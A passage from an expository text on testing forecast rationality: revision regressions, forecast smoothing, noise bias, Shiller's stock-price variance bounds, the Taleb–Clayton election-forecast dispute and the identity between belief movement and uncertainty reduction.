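Both studies followed forecasts of one fixed event, while most earlier work compared forecasts of different events, each made the same length of time ahead. Nordhaus (1985), the working-paper version of *Forecasting Efficiency*, argued that following one event gives a more powerful test in certain circumstances. One reason is that the final error is the sum of all the later revisions, so it contains every surprise between now and the outcome, whereas the next revision contains only the surprises of one step.

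The method also helps when nobody can establish the outcome. Regnier gives the example of the US National Hurricane Center, which issues probabilities of strong winds at particular places. If the strongest wind misses every working instrument, no one can be sure whether it crossed the threshold.

### Why forecasters smooth

Nordhaus, quoted by Regnier, wrote that "efficient forecasts appear jagged because they incorporate all news quickly". Inefficient forecasts look smoother because they incorporate news gradually, which economists call forecast smoothing.

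Suppose that a forecaster knows the correct expectation $X_n$ but dislikes changing her published forecast $F_n$. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, describe her as minimising her expected squared error plus a penalty of $\alpha(F_n - F_{n-1})^2$. Her best choice is

$$F_n = \lambda F_{n-1} + (1-\lambda)X_n, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

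Subtracting the same equation for the previous date gives

$$F_n - F_{n-1} = \lambda\,(F_{n-1} - F_{n-2}) + (1-\lambda)(X_n - X_{n-1}).$$

The last term is fresh news and averages zero, so the slope on the previous revision is $\lambda$. With $\alpha = 1$, she moves her forecast half the remaining distance each time. If news justifies raising an inflation forecast from 2% to 4% and no more news arrives, she publishes 3%, then 3.5%, then 3.75%.

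One proposed explanation for gradual revisions is that forecasters are protecting their reputations. Clients want a consistent story, and a forecaster who changes her mind sharply may look as though she was wrong before. Nordhaus and Durlauf found the pattern of adjustments consistent with an aversion to large, rapid changes, and saw possible signs that forecasters also drift towards the consensus. Weather forecasters face a similar pressure. Richardson notes in a University of Reading thesis that users can lose confidence in a forecasting system when successive forecasts for the same time are inconsistent.

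Another possible cause is the effort of revising. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turén, 2024) documents that professional forecasters change their inflation forecasts rarely and by large amounts, and explains this with a fixed cost of revision combined with concern about what other forecasters say. Forecasters delay responding to news that is too small to justify a revision, so a tester who has noticed the news can predict part of the eventual revision.

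Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that reputation explains most of the pattern. They regressed the final forecast error on the latest revision, so their version of the test uses outcomes. Academic economists, who forecast only for outside readers, showed less rigidity than commercial banks. Coibion and Gorodnichenko expected the opposite if reputation were the cause. The slope was also positive for ordinary consumers, who answer anonymously, and for expectations inferred from financial markets, where traders lose money by smoothing. But all these series are averages or market aggregates, and averaging can produce the pattern by itself.

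### Averages of rational forecasters

Suppose the price of oil is going to rise by $12. Many forecasters start with an estimate of zero, and each privately receives one noisy reading of the coming change per day. The readings are right on average, and the noise in a single reading is as large as the forecasters' initial uncertainty. If both are normally distributed, the correct estimate after $k$ readings is the sum of the readings divided by $k+1$.

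If one forecaster's first reading is 20, her estimate becomes 10. She therefore expects her second reading to be 10, which would make her next estimate (20 + 10)/3, again 10. Her expected revision is zero, as it should be.

When we average over the whole group, the private errors cancel, so the average reading is 12 every day and the average estimate goes from 0 to 6, then 8, then 9. If the price were going to fall by $12, the average estimate would go from 0 to −6, then −8, then −9. In both cases the second revision of the average is one third of the first, so a tester could predict it perfectly. The average is not any one member's conditional expectation, and no member could have made this prediction, because each saw only her own readings.

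Coibion and Gorodnichenko derive the general result for a quantity that changes over time. If each forecaster optimally puts weight $G$ on new information and $1-G$ on her previous forecast, regressing the error of the average forecast on its latest revision gives a slope of $(1-G)/G$. In a second model, where a fraction $\lambda$ of forecasters receives no news in a given period and the rest receive all the news, the same regression gives a slope of $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$.

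For average US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, they estimate a slope of 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. After the average forecast rose by one point, inflation was typically 1.23 points higher than the revised forecast. This slope implies a $\lambda$ of about 0.55.

If a consensus forecast fails the test, someone who sees the consensus can improve it. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a calculation that adjusting consensus forecasts for their latest revision would have cut the mean squared error by about 5% between 2007 and 2009. But the forecasters did not see the average when they submitted their forecasts, so the failure does not show that they were irrational. Testing their rationality requires individual forecast paths.

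*Information Rigidities* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014) used such paths, drawn from 188,639 individual forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries. It ran Nordhaus's regression of each revision on the previous one, which doesn't require choosing among successive official estimates of actual growth. At the shortest horizon, the slope was 0.40 for average forecasts and 0.20 for individual ones, so averaging accounts for roughly half of the predictability. Individual forecasters seem to smooth their forecasts as well. Infrequent updating can't be the main reason, since 80% to 90% of them changed their forecast at least once in any three months.

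### Weather forecasts and market prices

A tester can also use predictors from outside the forecast path. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compares public weather forecasts with prices on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Traders buy contracts on whether the next day's high temperature in a US city will fall within a given range, such as 82–83°F. The prices for the different ranges together give a probability distribution, and Crosier uses its mean as the market's forecast. The data cover seven cities and 7,590 city-days up to August 2026.

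The revision test uses the National Blend of Models, a statistical combination that the National Weather Service updates hourly. It is separate from the service's official forecast, which people edit. Crosier regressed each revision of the Blend on the market's forecast minus the Blend's just before the update. Over 112,491 observations, the slope was 0.042, with a t-statistic of 15.9, and it was positive in all seven cities. If the market's forecast was 1°F higher than the Blend's, the next update raised the Blend by 0.042°F on average.

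That is a tiny amount per update. A typical disagreement of 1.49°F predicts a move of 0.063°F, while a typical revision is 0.43°F, so the disagreement explains only about 2% of the variation in revisions. But the effect accumulates, and by its last update the Blend had closed about 15% of its gap to the market. The market was also more accurate after the first hour of trading, with a root-mean-square error of 2.44°F, against 2.70°F for the Blend.

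The test was stricter than Nordhaus's. The Blend combines weather models and does not use market prices, so its revisions could be unpredictable from its own inputs but still predictable from the market. The result shows that the Blend leaves out useful public information, but does not show that it handles its own inputs badly.

### What noise does to the slope

So far we have assumed that the tester knows each estimate exactly. But a survey respondent may round or mistype, and a language model may give different numbers when asked the same question twice. Suppose the tester records $R_n = X_n + e_n$, where the true estimates $X_n$ form a martingale and the errors $e_n$ average zero and are independent of everything else. Let the true estimates have a variance of 0.04 across questions and the errors a variance of 0.01.

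The tester regresses $R_{n+1} - R_n$ on $R_n$. The true revision is uncorrelated with the present estimate, and the new error $e_{n+1}$ is uncorrelated with the old one. But $e_n$ appears in the predictor with a plus sign and in the revision with a minus sign, so

$$\text{slope} = \frac{-\mathrm{Var}(e_n)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_n) + \mathrm{Var}(e_n)} = \frac{-0.01}{0.04 + 0.01} = -0.2.$$

An unusually high reading probably contains some upward error, which the next reading will not repeat. If the average is 50%, a reading of 90% will be followed by one of 82% on average, even though the forecaster has done nothing wrong. Noise can also hide a real fault. With these variances, a forecaster whose true slope is +0.25 would have a measured slope of exactly zero.

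The bias is usually worse when the predictor is the previous revision, because true revisions tend to vary less than true estimates. The slope for a perfect martingale is then

$$\frac{-\mathrm{Var}(e_n)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_n - X_{n-1}) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(e_n)}.$$

With a true revision variance of 0.005, this is −0.4, and as the noise comes to dominate it approaches −0.5.

Economists have argued over how much of their own evidence recording error explains. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, regressed final errors on revisions for US inflation forecasts. The slopes were positive for the consensus but between −0.32 and −0.36 for individuals, which would normally suggest that individuals overreact to news. They then calculated that, if the true slope were zero, recording error with a standard deviation of 0.82 to 0.94 percentage points would produce these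 negative slopes, assuming the errors are independent over time. They separately estimated all the noise peculiar to individual forecasters at 0.72 to 0.99 points.

They conclude that the negative slopes are robust, because recording error would have to make up most of the noise to account for them, and it is unlikely to be the only source of noise. But the margin is narrow, since by their figures the total noise exceeds the required amount at three of the four forecast horizons. *Noise in Expectations* (2024) reports a related problem in analysts' forecasts, where noise grows with the forecast horizon and this alone reverses the sign of the slope at long horizons, whether analysts overreact or underreact.

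The source of the noise matters. Juodis and Kučinskas imagine Bob, whose view of the economy depends on whether his football team won yesterday. Bob's published forecasts contain this noise, so their reversals violate martingale consistency, and a user would benefit from moving each forecast partway back to the average. But the cause is not overreaction to economic news. If the noise comes only from recording the forecasts, Bob's beliefs may be martingale-consistent.

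A tester who can take two independent readings of the same estimate can remove the bias from recording noise by using one reading as the predictor and the other as the starting point of the revision, so that no error appears in both. Averaging several readings only shrinks the bias. With five readings at each date, the slope of −0.2 becomes about −0.05.

In Crosier's regression, noise pushes the slope upwards. If the Blend is briefly too low by chance, the market's disagreement with it is larger and the Blend's next revision is likely to be upward, even if traders have no extra information. Some of the 0.042 may come from this. But the Blend kept moving towards the market over many hours, whereas a brief fluctuation would vanish at the next update. The market's greater accuracy also suggests that traders had real information.

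### Dependent questions and sample size

The 112,491 observations in the weather study are far from independent. They come from about 1,700 dates, and one cold front can surprise forecasters in New York, Philadelphia and Chicago on the same day. If $m$ revisions all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A hundred questions about the same election, with a correlation of 0.2 between their revisions, are worth fewer than five independent questions. A tester who ignored this would often report a drift when all she had seen was one surprising week of news.

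Dependence over time is less of a problem. For a martingale, each revision averages zero given all earlier information, so revisions from periods that do not overlap are uncorrelated. Dovern and colleagues measured revisions over three months and compared each with the one from three months earlier to avoid overlap. The simplest way to handle questions that share news is to average them within each date and treat each date as one observation. Crosier did this in the accuracy tests. Coibion and Gorodnichenko instead calculated standard errors that allow for correlation both between series and over time, as did Dovern and colleagues.

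Detecting a small drift takes many revisions, even if they are independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a mean drift $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about $7.8\,s^2/\delta^2$ revisions, where $s$ is their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, detecting a drift of one point takes about 780 revisions, and detecting half a point takes over 3,000. A strong correlation between successive revisions is much easier to detect, and about 50 pairs are enough for a correlation of 0.4.

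Economic surveys seldom provide many forecasts of the same event. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a 2003 Bank of England working paper, had seven inflation outcomes, typically with 23 monthly forecasts of each. In *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, Clements (1997) proposed pooling events to make the test more powerful. Pooling assumes that the forecaster has a similar fault across events, since underreaction on half of them and overreaction on the other half may cancel out and leave no slope.

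Coibion and Gorodnichenko warn that a researcher who tries enough predictors $Z_n$ is bound to find one that seems to predict the revisions. If she tests 20 useless predictors at a 5% threshold, she should expect one false positive. She can guard against this by choosing the predictor before looking at the revisions, or by checking it again on dates she did not use to find it.

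## Excess volatility in stock prices and election forecasts

People who distrust a forecast often complain that it jumps around too much. The regressions in the previous section test whether someone could have foreseen the revisions, so they don't address this complaint directly. But the martingale property allows large revisions only if they are rare, which limits how much correct forecasts can vary. In 1981 economists used this limit to argue that stock prices are too volatile to be rational forecasts of dividends. After the 2016 US presidential election, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, similarly criticized election forecasters.

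### The variance bound

Write $Y$ for the outcome, $X$ for the forecast and $U = Y - X$ for the error. If $X$ is the conditional expectation of $Y$, nothing the forecaster knew can predict $U$, and she certainly knew $X$. The forecast and the error are therefore uncorrelated, and the variances of uncorrelated quantities add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(U).$$

A variance can't be negative, so $\mathrm{Var}(X) \le \mathrm{Var}(Y)$. A correct forecast can't vary more than the thing it forecasts.

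In the two-coin example, let $Y$ be 1 for the biased coin and 0 for the fair one, so its variance is 0.25. After one toss, the correct forecast has a variance of about 0.025, and its error has the remaining 0.225. Further tosses would shift variance from the error to the forecast, until the forecaster knew which coin it was and her forecast had the full variance of 0.25.

If a forecaster breaks the bound, her own forecasts predict her errors. For any forecast, good or bad,

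$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, U) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(X) - \mathrm{Var}(U)\big],$$

which is negative whenever $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ exceeds $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. Her high forecasts then tend to be too high and her low ones too low. A regression of errors on forecasts would find the same fault, and it would find milder cases too. The forecaster who answers 0.70 after heads instead of 0.615 overreacts, but her forecasts have a variance of only 0.039, far below the limit of 0.25.

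Probability forecasts can't break the bound if their average matches the average outcome. Because a forecast $X$ lies between 0 and 1, $X^2 \le X$. If both the forecasts and the outcomes average $m$, the variance of the forecasts is therefore at most $m - m^2$, which is the variance of the outcomes. The bound is more useful for quantities with no upper limit, such as prices.

### Shiller's test

Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes*, applied the bound to the American stock market. In the simplest theory of share prices, a share is worth the expected value of its future dividends, adjusted for inflation and discounted at a constant rate. It has the same structure as a critic's value estimate, with dividends as the rewards. If $d_t$ is the dividend for year $t$, then

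$$p_t = E_t[p_t^*], \qquad p_t^* = \gamma d_t + \gamma^2 d_{t+1} + \gamma^3 d_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $p_t^*$ is the price an investor with perfect foresight of dividends would pay. The actual price is a forecast of $p_t^*$, so it should vary less.

Shiller used Standard and Poor's index from 1871 to 1979 and a version of the Dow Jones index from 1928 to 1979 that follows the same 30 companies throughout. He divided prices and dividends by their long-run growth trend to make the years comparable. He set the discount rate to the average dividend divided by the average price, which was 4.8% for the Standard and Poor's index.

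The perfect-foresight price $p^*$ depends on dividends after 1979, which Shiller could not know. He set its 1979 value to the average price over the whole period and worked backwards, computing each year's $p^*$ from that year's dividend and the next year's $p^*$. The choice of 1979 value matters little in the early years, because discounting shrinks any error in it to 0.6% of its original size by 1871.

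| Standard deviation | Standard and Poor's | Dow Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 50.12 | 355.9 |
| Perfect-foresight price (upper limit) | 8.97 | 26.80 |
| Yearly surprise in the price | 25.57 | 242.1 |
| Upper limit on the surprise | 4.72 | 32.20 |

Actual prices varied between five and thirteen times as much as the theory allows. The perfect-foresight price hardly moves because it averages dividends over decades, and dividends were fairly steady. Even in the Great Depression, dividends on the Standard and Poor's index were 10% to 25% below trend in only four years. Shiller asked readers to imagine a local weather forecaster whose forecasts swung like the actual price while temperatures moved as little as the perfect-foresight price.

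The last two rows of the table come from a separate bound on the yearly surprise, which is the new price plus the dividend, minus the amount that would have given investors their normal return. Except for a constant factor, it is the TD error of a critic. To limit its size, let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of a year's news about the dividend due $k$ years later. A dividend differs from its long-run average by the sum of all the news about it, which arrives in separate years and is uncorrelated, so $\mathrm{Var}(d) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2$. The price surprise adds up one year's news about every future dividend, discounted. It is largest if all that news points the same way, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

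$$\sigma(\text{surprise}) \le \sum_k \gamma^{k+1}\sigma_k \le \sigma(d)\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}}.$$

Nobody observes when investors learn about a dividend, so Shiller had to allow for the timing that would give price surprises the largest variance, which is a smooth flow of news. If investors instead learn in rare, large batches, the price makes a few large jumps, but the variance of its surprises is smaller because so little happens in between.

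Shiller also ran a regression like those in the previous section, using the price to predict the next surprise. The slopes were −0.15 for the Standard and Poor's index and −0.24 for the Dow, and both were statistically significant, so high prices tended to precede disappointing returns. But the regressions explained only about 9% and 12% of the variation in surprises. Shiller thought comparing volatilities would reveal the problem more clearly than a regression in shorter samples. If dividends never changed, it would be obvious that news about dividends wasn't moving prices, but a regression on a few decades of data might well find no significant slope.

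### LeRoy and Porter's equality

Stephen LeRoy and Richard Porter (1981), in *The Present-Value Relation*, independently derived the same bound and went a step further. The forecast error $p_t^* - p_t$ is the sum of all later surprises, each discounted back to year $t$. The surprises are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add, and the bound becomes an equality:

$$\mathrm{Var}(p^*) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{surprise}).$$

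If investors learn about dividends earlier, prices vary more, but later surprises are smaller by an amount that exactly compensates. The equality therefore holds however much investors know. (For probabilities, where there is no discounting, it says that squared revisions add up on average to the uncertainty they remove.)

LeRoy and Porter tested post-war data for the Standard and Poor's index and three large companies, using earnings instead of dividends. They also found prices too volatile, but the evidence was weaker than Shiller's ratios suggest. West (1988) reports in *Bubbles, Fads and Stock Price Volatility Tests* that the violation of the bound was statistically significant in only one of the four data sets.

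### Three assumptions under attack

Merton (1985), in *On the Current State of the Stock Market Rationality Hypothesis*, separates the three economic assumptions behind Shiller's test: investors forecast dividends rationally, they require a constant expected real return, and dividends fluctuate with a fixed variance around a steady growth trend. If prices fail the test, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but it need not be rational forecasting. Critics also doubted that a century of data was enough to measure the variances.

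Flavin (1983), in *Excess Volatility in the Financial Markets*, examined that statistical problem using bonds. In theory, the yield on a 20-year bond is a forecast of the average short-term interest rate over the next 20 years. She calculated what a test on 25 years of quarterly data would find in an imaginary market where this theory holds exactly. In that market, the true variance of the perfect-foresight yield was six times that of the actual yield, so the bound was easily satisfied.

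A tester would usually have concluded the opposite. A 25-year sample contains little more than one non-overlapping 20-year period, so the perfect-foresight yield barely moves within it, and measuring the yield's variance around the sample average misses most of the variation. This error alone produced false violations 17% of the time. When Flavin also filled in the unknown final value with the sample average, as Shiller had done, the actual yield appeared too volatile with 99.9% probability.

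Flavin estimated the bound for real US Treasury bonds in a way that avoided this bias, and the bonds satisfied it. She was more cautious about stocks. She wrote that correcting for the sample average would hardly change Shiller's result on yearly surprises, since he had over a century of data, but that his removal of the growth trend might have introduced other biases.

The economist Allan Kleidon also criticized the treatment of the trend, as did Marsh and Merton (1986) in *Dividend variability and variance bounds tests for the rationality of stock market*. If dividends can drift permanently away from their old trend, they have no fixed variance for a sample to estimate. Marsh and Merton pointed out that managers smooth dividends, so prices may respond quickly to changes in a company's fortunes while dividends respond slowly. They constructed an example in which prices are rational but always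 vary more within the sample than the perfect-foresight price, however long the sample is.

In a single election, the outcome is one fixed number with no variance along the forecast's path, so any forecast that moves varies more than the outcome. The variance bound doesn't apply here because it compares forecasts and outcomes across many elections. A stock market whose dividends never return to a trend is somewhat similar, because a century of its history is closer to one long path than to a hundred separate trials.

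Kleidon simulated rational markets in which dividends change by random percentages each year. Half the simulated histories violated the bound as badly as Shiller's data did when the average dividend was 1.5% of the share price, but only 5% did when it was 4%. Shiller replied that the historical average dividend was nearer 5% of the share price, and at that level only 1% of the simulated histories violate the bound as badly.

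Later tests did not assume that dividends return to a fixed trend. West found that these tests typically reduced the measured excess volatility by a factor of about ten but did not remove it. To check whether the studies that found little excess could have detected it, he simulated a market in which fads caused more than half of the variance in price changes and took almost four years to fade by half. Kleidon's test on one-year price changes found excess volatility in only 6 of 1,000 simulated histories.

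Shiller's later survey, *From Efficient Markets Theory to Behavioral Finance* (2003), cites another test by West that allows for wandering dividends, in which the variance of price surprises was 4 to 20 times its limit. But Shiller also notes that the simple theory fits the data considerably better if the growth rate of dividends can itself shift permanently, because a small change in expected growth justifies a large change in price.

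### Changing discount rates

The hardest objection to test is that investors may require different returns at different times. When they demand higher returns, perhaps because they are more worried about risk, they discount future dividends more heavily, and prices fall even without news about dividends. Shiller conceded in 1981 that if discount rates could vary without restriction, no data could refute the theory, because some series of rates would always reproduce the actual prices.

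Shiller therefore calculated how much the rates would have to vary. For the Standard and Poor's index, the standard deviation of the yearly real rate would have to be at least 4.4 percentage points, which implies a normal range of about −4% to 13.5%. For the Dow, the range would be −8% to 17%. He thought such large swings were implausible.

In 2003 Shiller compared actual prices with perfect-foresight prices that used two observable measures of the discount rate. Real interest rates were very low in the 1930s, so discounting by them implied that stocks should have been expensive, but the market was depressed. Discounting by consumption (on the theory that people value an extra dollar more when they are poorer) gave a peak in 1929 and a trough in 1933, as in the real market. But this match assumes that investors in 1929 foresaw the Depression. To make the series volatile enough, Shiller also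 had to assume that investors were absurdly averse to risk.

Most economists now accept that stock prices vary more than the theory with a constant discount rate allows, but they disagree about why. Shiller reports a 1991 study by John Campbell which found that most of the movement in the overall market contained information about future returns, not future dividends. When prices are high relative to dividends, low returns tend to follow. Investors might rationally accept low returns at such times because they feel secure, or they might be overpaying out of enthusiasm. Price and dividend data look the same in both cases.

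### The missing model of information

LeRoy and Steigerwald (1995), in *Volatility*, identify a flaw in the variance bound that remains even with ideal data on dividends. To decide whether a violation is larger than chance would produce, a tester must know how volatile rational prices would be, which depends on how much investors know about future dividends. If they know only past dividends, the price moves little relative to dividends. If they are well informed, it varies almost as much as the perfect-foresight price. The theory doesn't specify how much they know, so the tester has no single threshold.

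LeRoy and Steigerwald measured the effect by simulating 117-year histories in which investors could see dividends a given number of years ahead. They set the threshold so that the test would wrongly reject rational prices about 5% of the time if investors saw two years ahead. When investors saw five years ahead, the test wrongly rejected rational prices 37% of the time. Setting the threshold for five years fixed this but made the test almost useless, because it then rejected rational prices 3% of the time and prices with added noise only 4% of the time.

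A test based on an equality like LeRoy and Porter's did much better because it counts both price movements and later surprises. Combined with a statistical model of dividends, it detected the noise at least 97% of the time and gave false alarms in at most 6% of cases. Without the dividend model, it still detected the noise about two-thirds of the time. LeRoy and Steigerwald report that tests of this kind find significant excess volatility in real US data, whatever the tester assumes about investors' information. This is better evidence than the large ratios in Shiller's table, although it still depends on a constant discount rate.

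### Taleb's case against the 2016 forecasts

Taleb (2018), in *Election Predictions as Martingales*, objected to election forecasters who spoke of great uncertainty but revised their probabilities sharply, for example from 48% to 15%. Probabilities with the right average can't violate the variance bound, so he based his argument on option pricing instead. He treated a forecast as the price of a binary option, which here pays 1 if the candidate wins more than 50% of the vote and nothing otherwise.

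Taleb's model starts from the expected vote share, which must itself be a martingale and stay between 0 and 1. He obtains it by transforming an unbounded random process with constant volatility $\sigma$. If $Y$ is the expected share now, $\tau$ is the time left and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, his formula for the probability of winning can be rearranged as

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(Y)}{\sqrt{1 - e^{-2\sigma^2\tau}}}\right).$$

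The denominator grows with the remaining uncertainty, which moves the probability towards $Y$. A candidate with an expected share of 52% has an 84% chance of winning if the standard deviation of the final share is 2 points, a 66% chance if it is 5 points, and a 58% chance if it is 10 points.

Greater uncertainty also makes the forecast less sensitive to news. In a tied race, a one-point gain in the expected share raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 69% if the standard deviation is 2 points, but only to about 54% if it is 10. Taleb concluded that a forecaster facing a very uncertain election should stay near 50%. If her published probabilities swing widely, he argued, a trader could profit at her expense by buying and selling bets priced at them. An arbitrage is a trade that cannot lose and may gain.

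### The reply and the premise in dispute

In *Election Predictions Are Arbitrage-Free* (2019), Aubrey Clayton replies that all such forecasts are free of arbitrage under mild assumptions, and that Taleb's rule of thumb about uncertainty is false.

A simple case shows why arbitrage is hard to find. Suppose a forecast stands at 48% and will next move to either 15% or 80%. A trader who sells at 48% gains if it falls and loses if it rises, so she has no sure profit. The price is fair if the probability of a rise is 33/65, or about 51%. As long as the forecast can move in either direction at each step and ends at 0 or 1, there are probabilities for the moves that make the whole path a martingale. A trader who believes in different probabilities may expect to make money, but she could lose it. The argument resembles Molavi's finding that almost any sequence of beliefs is coherent under some model.

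Taleb's rule of thumb also fails in the simplest version of his own model, where the chance of winning depends on the expected lead divided by the standard deviation of the remaining change. If the race starts tied and opinion becomes twice as volatile, the remaining uncertainty doubles, but so do the movements in the expected lead. Their ratio stays the same, and so does every probability on the path. Volatile opinion steadies the forecast only if the expected lead moves by the same amount as before while more uncertainty remains.

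Even correct forecasts of a tied race move a great deal in this model. Once half of the total variance has accumulated, the forecast probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so it is at 15% or lower in 15% of such races.

Taleb and Clayton disagree about whether a tester may assume how volatile the expected vote will be for the rest of the campaign. Taleb's formula requires a value of $\sigma$, and if the tester estimates it from past swings and assumes it will stay constant, some published probabilities will look much too extreme. Clayton requires only that some consistent set of beliefs could have produced the forecasts. His conclusion about arbitrage is correct, but freedom from arbitrage is a low standard, since a forecaster can meet it and still be consistently wrong.

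A tester could find a fault without guessing $\sigma$ if the forecaster published her expected vote share and its uncertainty along with the probability. Suppose that three months before an election she gives the final share a standard deviation of 2 points, and news arrives at a steady rate. Her expected share should move by about 1.2 points in a typical month. If it moves by 4 points in the first month, either something very unusual has happened or she understated the uncertainty.

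### Polls that move predictably

Opinion polls are a poor guide to that uncertainty because some of their movement is temporary. In *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls So Variable When Votes Are So Predictable?*, Gelman and King (1993) noted that polls swung widely even though political scientists could forecast the result fairly well from the economy and other conditions months before election day. They argued that voters learn during the campaign how these conditions bear on their choice, so their stated preferences move towards the result that the conditions already implied.

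Some swings may occur without voters changing their minds. In *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2016), Gelman, Goel and colleagues studied a large panel of Xbox users during the 2012 campaign and concluded that most of the apparent shifts in support reflected changes in who was willing to answer. Supporters are less inclined to take part in a survey when their candidate is having a bad week.

A forecast for election day should already allow for temporary swings in the polls, such as a lead that shrinks after a party's convention. *Information, Incentives, and Goals in Election Forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) describes forecasts that do this by combining polls with political and economic conditions and a model of how opinion changes.

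A tester who treats every swing in the polls as permanent will overestimate the uncertainty about the result. A forecaster can therefore reasonably be confident while the polls are volatile, which weakens Taleb's argument. But if the swings are mostly temporary, she has little reason to let her probability follow them, which supports his suspicion.

### What a single path can show

The fair-bet argument limits the chance of large forecast swings without requiring a model of opinion. A fall from 48% to 15% is a rise for the other side from 52% to 85%. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of ever seeing this is at most 52/85, or 61%, so the revision that Taleb highlighted is unremarkable. A later return from 15% to 48% has a chance of at most 31%, so the chance of a full round trip is at most 19%. Three round trips in a row would have a chance of at most 0.7% and would be good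 reason to doubt her. A single path can provide strong evidence against a forecaster only if it reverses repeatedly or makes a move that she considered almost impossible.

Otherwise, the amount of movement mostly reflects how information arrived. Suppose two faultless forecasters follow a tied election, but one reads every poll and the other learns nothing until the votes are in. The first forecast may move between 20% and 80% for months, while the second stays at 50% until election night. A tester who sees only the first path can't tell good use of the polls from overreaction without knowing how informative the polls were.

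Hindsight is also unreliable. The yield on ten-year US bonds rose steeply in the late 1960s, and Flavin remarks that in 1969 this could have looked like an overreaction to a temporary rise in short-term rates. Short-term rates then reached extraordinary levels between 1979 and 1982, which justified the earlier rise in yields. She also describes the "peso problem", in which reasonable expectations look mistaken because the event that traders feared does not occur in the sample. It is named after a period when forward prices for the Mexican peso were persistently too low because traders had rationally allowed for a devaluation that did not happen in the years under study.

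Running more tests on the same history doesn't supply the missing evidence. Merton imagines asking the 3,000 or so students he has taught to flip a coin until it lands tails. The longest run will more likely than not contain at least 12 heads, and a researcher who heard only about that student would put the probability of such a run at 0.00025. The same kind of selection occurs when researchers try many theories on the same century of stock prices and publish the striking results.

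Showing excess volatility usually requires many separate paths or a defensible model of how information arrives. In 100 unrelated races that all start at 50%, correct forecasts for a candidate chosen in advance should fall to 15% in at most 59 races on average. If 80 did, chance would be a poor explanation, even if no single path looked suspicious. The stock market allows a partial version of this test because it contains thousands of companies. Shiller cites research that attributes 75% to 80% of the differences between companies in the ratio of book value to market price to differences in their later profits. Investors thus appear to forecast much better when they compare companies with one another than when they value the market as a whole, which has only one history to examine.

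## Comparing belief movement with uncertainty reduction

To judge whether a forecast moves too much, a tester needs a measure of how much the forecaster learned. Augenblick and Rabin use the fall in her uncertainty. If she updates correctly, her forecast moves on average exactly as much as her uncertainty falls, however the information arrives.

The uncertainty of a probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, the variance of an outcome coded 0 or 1. It is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0 at 0% or 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in uncertainty from the start of a path to its end. Movement is the sum of the squared revisions along the path. Abigail, the voter who went from 35% to 54%, 78% and then 44%, has a movement of 0.19² + 0.24² + 0.34², or 0.21. Her uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.228 to 0.246.

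### Deriving the identity

Let $p$ be the present estimate and $p'$ the next one. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$(p'-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\big] = (1-2p)(p'-p).$$

The left side is the movement in one step minus the uncertainty reduction. The right side is the revision multiplied by a number known beforehand, as in the regression tests, so it averages zero for a martingale. Adding up the steps gives

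$$E[\text{movement}] = E[\text{uncertainty reduction}]$$

over any stretch of the path. The difference between the two averages is the excess movement.

If a path ends in certainty, its expected movement equals its initial uncertainty, $p_0(1-p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the first estimate. In an election where each of two candidates starts with a 50% chance, the expected movement is 0.25, whether the forecaster reads every poll or learns nothing until the votes are in. In the second case, the forecast makes a single jump of 50 percentage points, so its movement is 0.5² = 0.25.

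Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the identity with the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. If the first toss is a tail, the estimate falls from 0.25 to 0, a movement of 0.0625. If it is a head, the estimate rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

In the two-coin example, the first toss produces an average squared revision of 0.65 × 0.115² + 0.35 × 0.214², or 0.0247. Average uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.2253. This match is not evidence that the forecaster updated correctly, because at $p = 0.5$ the factor $1-2p$ is zero and the two quantities are equal however she updates. The forecaster who overreacts to heads by answering 0.70 gets 0.042 for both quantities.

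The comparison becomes informative at the second toss. After one head, a correct forecaster at 0.615 has an expected movement of 0.0234 and an equal expected uncertainty reduction. If she would move to 0.80 instead of the correct 0.719 after a second head, her expected movement would be 0.039 and her expected uncertainty reduction 0.052. She would seem to move too little, even though she overreacted to the second head.

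### The link to revision regressions

The excess movement in one step is the average of $(1-2p)(p'-p)$. For forecasts of 80%, $1-2p$ is −0.6, so if they fall by two percentage points on average, the excess movement is +0.012. Excess movement is positive when estimates predictably return towards 50% and negative when they predictably move away from it, in which case the forecaster becomes confident with too little movement.

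There is an exact relation to a regression slope. If a tester regresses revisions on $p - \tfrac12$, with no constant term, and gets a slope $b$, then

$$\text{excess movement per revision} = -2b \times \text{average of } (p-\tfrac12)^2.$$

With a slope of −0.05 and forecasts typically 30 percentage points from 50%, movement exceeds uncertainty reduction by 0.009 per revision. This regression is nearly the same as the one on the current estimate, except that it fixes 50% as the point forecasts return to.

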